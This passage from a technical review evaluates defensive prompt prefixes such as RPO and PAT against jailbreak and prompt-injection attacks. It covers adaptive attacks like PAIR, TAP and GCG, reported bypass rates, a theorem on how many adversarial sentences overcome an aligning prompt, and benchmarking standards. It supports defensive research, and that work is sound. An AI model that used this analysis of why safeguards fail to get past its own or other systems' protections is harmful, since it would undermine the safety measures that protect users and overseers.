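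It's unclear why the success rates of PAIR and TAP rose from 1% or 2% to between 13% and 21%. Neither attack needs the weights or the prefix, because a helper model rewrites the request after reading the replies. If the helper model refined its prompts on the unprotected model in the main experiment, any user of a hosted service could reach the higher rates without learning the prefix.

All four are general-purpose attacks. Nasr and colleagues object to this practice of testing a new defense with a standard algorithm that has not been adapted to it. The 25% and 12% are therefore better read as lower limits on what an informed attacker could achieve.

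### Why training attacks may not cover new ones

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing RPO in 96% to 98% of cases. They also reported that defenses that train the model's weights on fixed attacks, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, failed.

One argument against training on a fixed set of attacks is that the resulting defense doesn't generalize to new ones. In most machine learning, a model that has overfitted to known cases is still somewhat useful because new cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't resemble them. With image classifiers, the only training that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

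This explains the weakness of defenses trained on attacks prepared in advance, such as DefensiveTokens, which failed against about half of the optimized injections. It explains RPO's failure less easily, because RPO regenerates its attacks against the current suffix during training. PAT also trains against a changing attack. Among the other defenses covered so far, only Liu and colleagues' retrieval defense does the same, and its attacks alter images. The question for RPO and PAT is therefore whether the attack used in training was strong enough.

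RPO probably does not train its suffix against the worst-case attack. It refreshes its attacks only about ten times in the whole run, and its GCG attack stops at the first string that breaks the suffix, which may be far weaker than the strongest one.

PAT's inner attack is small as well. If it tests one batch of 512 candidates per round, it tries 51,200 attack strings over the whole of training. That is a fifth of the 256,000 in a standard GCG run, which Nasr and colleagues describe as 500 steps of 512 candidates and consider weak. PAT's pseudocode can also be read as requiring more computation, in which case the inner attack would try about a million strings.

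A stronger inner attack might still not be enough, because fifteen or twenty tokens may be too few to resist a determined attacker, however well the search chooses them. SecPO's much stronger inner attack did make models harder to break, but it changes the weights. Training PAT with ten times the attack budget at several prefix lengths, then repeating the test with the prefix revealed, could show whether the weak inner attack or the short prefix is the problem.

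### A theoretical limit on aligning prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that an aligning prompt, meaning text placed in front of the input to encourage good behavior, can never give complete protection. Their argument treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

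Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ produces badly behaved text, $\mathbb{P}_+$ produces well-behaved text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source. Safety training makes $\alpha$ tiny but not zero. An input $s$ then works like evidence about which source is writing, and the odds of the bad source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

On average, each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by at least $e^{\beta}$, and each sentence of an aligning prompt divides them by at most $e^{\beta'}$. Here $\beta$ measures how different the two sources are.

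In a hypothetical model, the odds that the bad source writes the reply start at 1 in 100 million, with $\beta = 5$ and $\beta' = 10$. Each adversarial sentence multiplies these odds by about 148. After four sentences they are almost 5 to 1, so the bad source will probably write the reply. One aligning sentence at the start divides the odds by about 22,000, so the attacker needs six adversarial sentences instead of four to reach the same odds.

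The general result gives a length, in sentences, at which some adversarial input restores the bad behavior behind an aligning prompt of $|s_0|$ sentences, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln 4\Big) + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

The length of the attack needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt, so the prompt delays the attacker without stopping them. On a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 20 and $\beta'$ at 30. The ratio of these two parameters implies that the attacker needs about one and a half additional sentences for each aligning sentence. In their experiment, the model's default aligning prompt delayed the change in behavior by about one sentence.

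The theorem covers aligning prompts drawn from $\mathbb{P}_+$, meaning ordinary well-behaved text, so it may not fully apply to defensive prefixes. PAT uses a search to choose tokens for their effect, so they might shift the odds much further than ordinary sentences do. Soft prompts aren't text, and neither source defines a probability for them.

The reasoning can be extended to defensive prefixes. If a prefix divides the odds by some factor $K$, the attacker needs about $\ln K/\beta$ more sentences. With $\beta = 5$, even a factor of 10 billion requires only about five more sentences. A prefix could avoid this only by making the model respond less to later text, which would lower $\beta$. Defenses against prompt injection attempt something similar by training the model to disregard instructions in the data. The theorem assumes that $\beta$ never falls below a fixed value, so it doesn't establish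 whether these defenses succeed.

Another objection is that the theorem shows only that a suitable input exists, and attackers still have to find it. Nobody can extract $\mathbb{P}_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as a stand-in. They also score behavior one sentence at a time, whereas a jailbreaker usually needs a long and accurate answer. Their experiments measured tendencies such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and did not involve dangerous instructions. They acknowledge that the split into two sources is a simplification and leave checking how well it describes real models to later work.

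The theorem is no reason to prefer weight-level training, because a companion result extends it to any training that makes a behavior rare without removing it. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes bad behavior easier to trigger, though they leave this as a conjecture. Their estimate of $\beta$ for the same model was about five times as high after safety training as before it.

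### Common standards for testing

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 272 studies of prompt security and propose rules for comparing them. In their view, an attack success rate describes a whole configuration of model, attack, defense, set of requests and judge, so two rates are directly comparable only if all of these and their settings match.

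Their experiments give good reason for this strictness. Changing only the helper model in one attack on Qwen3-8B raised the attack's success rate from 27% to 61%. In another test, HarmBench's classifier labeled 83% to 94% of saved responses as harmful when it was given the attacker's full prompt, but only 3% to 18% of the same responses when it was given the original request. Differences in setup like these could explain why Mo et al. and Obidov et al. got such different results for PAIR on undefended Llama-2-7B.

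Hong and colleagues also re-tested RPO, the only optimized prefix or suffix among their nine defenses. They ran 20 attacks with 100 harmful requests on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. This was a harder test than reusing old attack strings because attacks that search step by step could respond to the defended model. However, they did not redesign the attacks for RPO. The average attack success rate was 37.9% without RPO and 41.2% with it. The next table gives the change for each judge.

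| Judge | Change in ASR with RPO (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading only the response | +3.2 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| HarmBench classifier | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| List of refusal phrases | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.7 |

RPO shows a reliable benefit only when a phrase list judges the responses, and that judge is the most likely to favor a suffix trained to produce refusals. According to the GPT judge, RPO turned a harmless response into a harmful one in 17.7% of attacked cases, so it must have turned a harmful response into a harmless one in about 14.5%. It lowered the success rates of two attacks by 36 points each and raised those of four others by 15 to 26 points, including GCG, which RPO was trained against. Poor transfer may explain part of this, since the suffixes that Zhou and colleagues released come from older models.

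The same experiment shows that a multiple-choice test alone is not enough to measure usefulness. With RPO, the models' scores fell by 1.8 points on multiple-choice questions but by 7.2 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer.

Hong and colleagues found that black-box attacks, which need only the model's replies, often backfired on the five open models. In 20.3% of cases, the model had answered the plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer once the attack had rewritten it. For six commercial models the figure was 4.2%. Some of the small open models apparently couldn't decode the disguised request, which lowers the attack success rate without making the model any safer. Most tests of defensive prefixes use models of about this size, so some of the low attack success rates they report may have the same cause.

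Matching configurations makes results comparable, but it doesn't make the attacks strong. Hong and colleagues tested only single messages, not longer conversations, and didn't have humans check their automated judges. Nasr and colleagues want people who propose defenses to try breaking them by hand, publish their code, and give human attackers the details of the defense. They also checked their own successful attacks manually, because automated judges can be fooled too. Even if a defense survives a test that meets all these conditions, that doesn't prove it is robust.

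The papers that introduced contrastive decoding, DRO, DDPO and the prompt-leaking defense AREA report no attacks optimized against these defenses, and *Soft Begging* has no experiments. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, so DDPO, whose average rates are all below 1.5%, may be the method that most needs an adaptive test.
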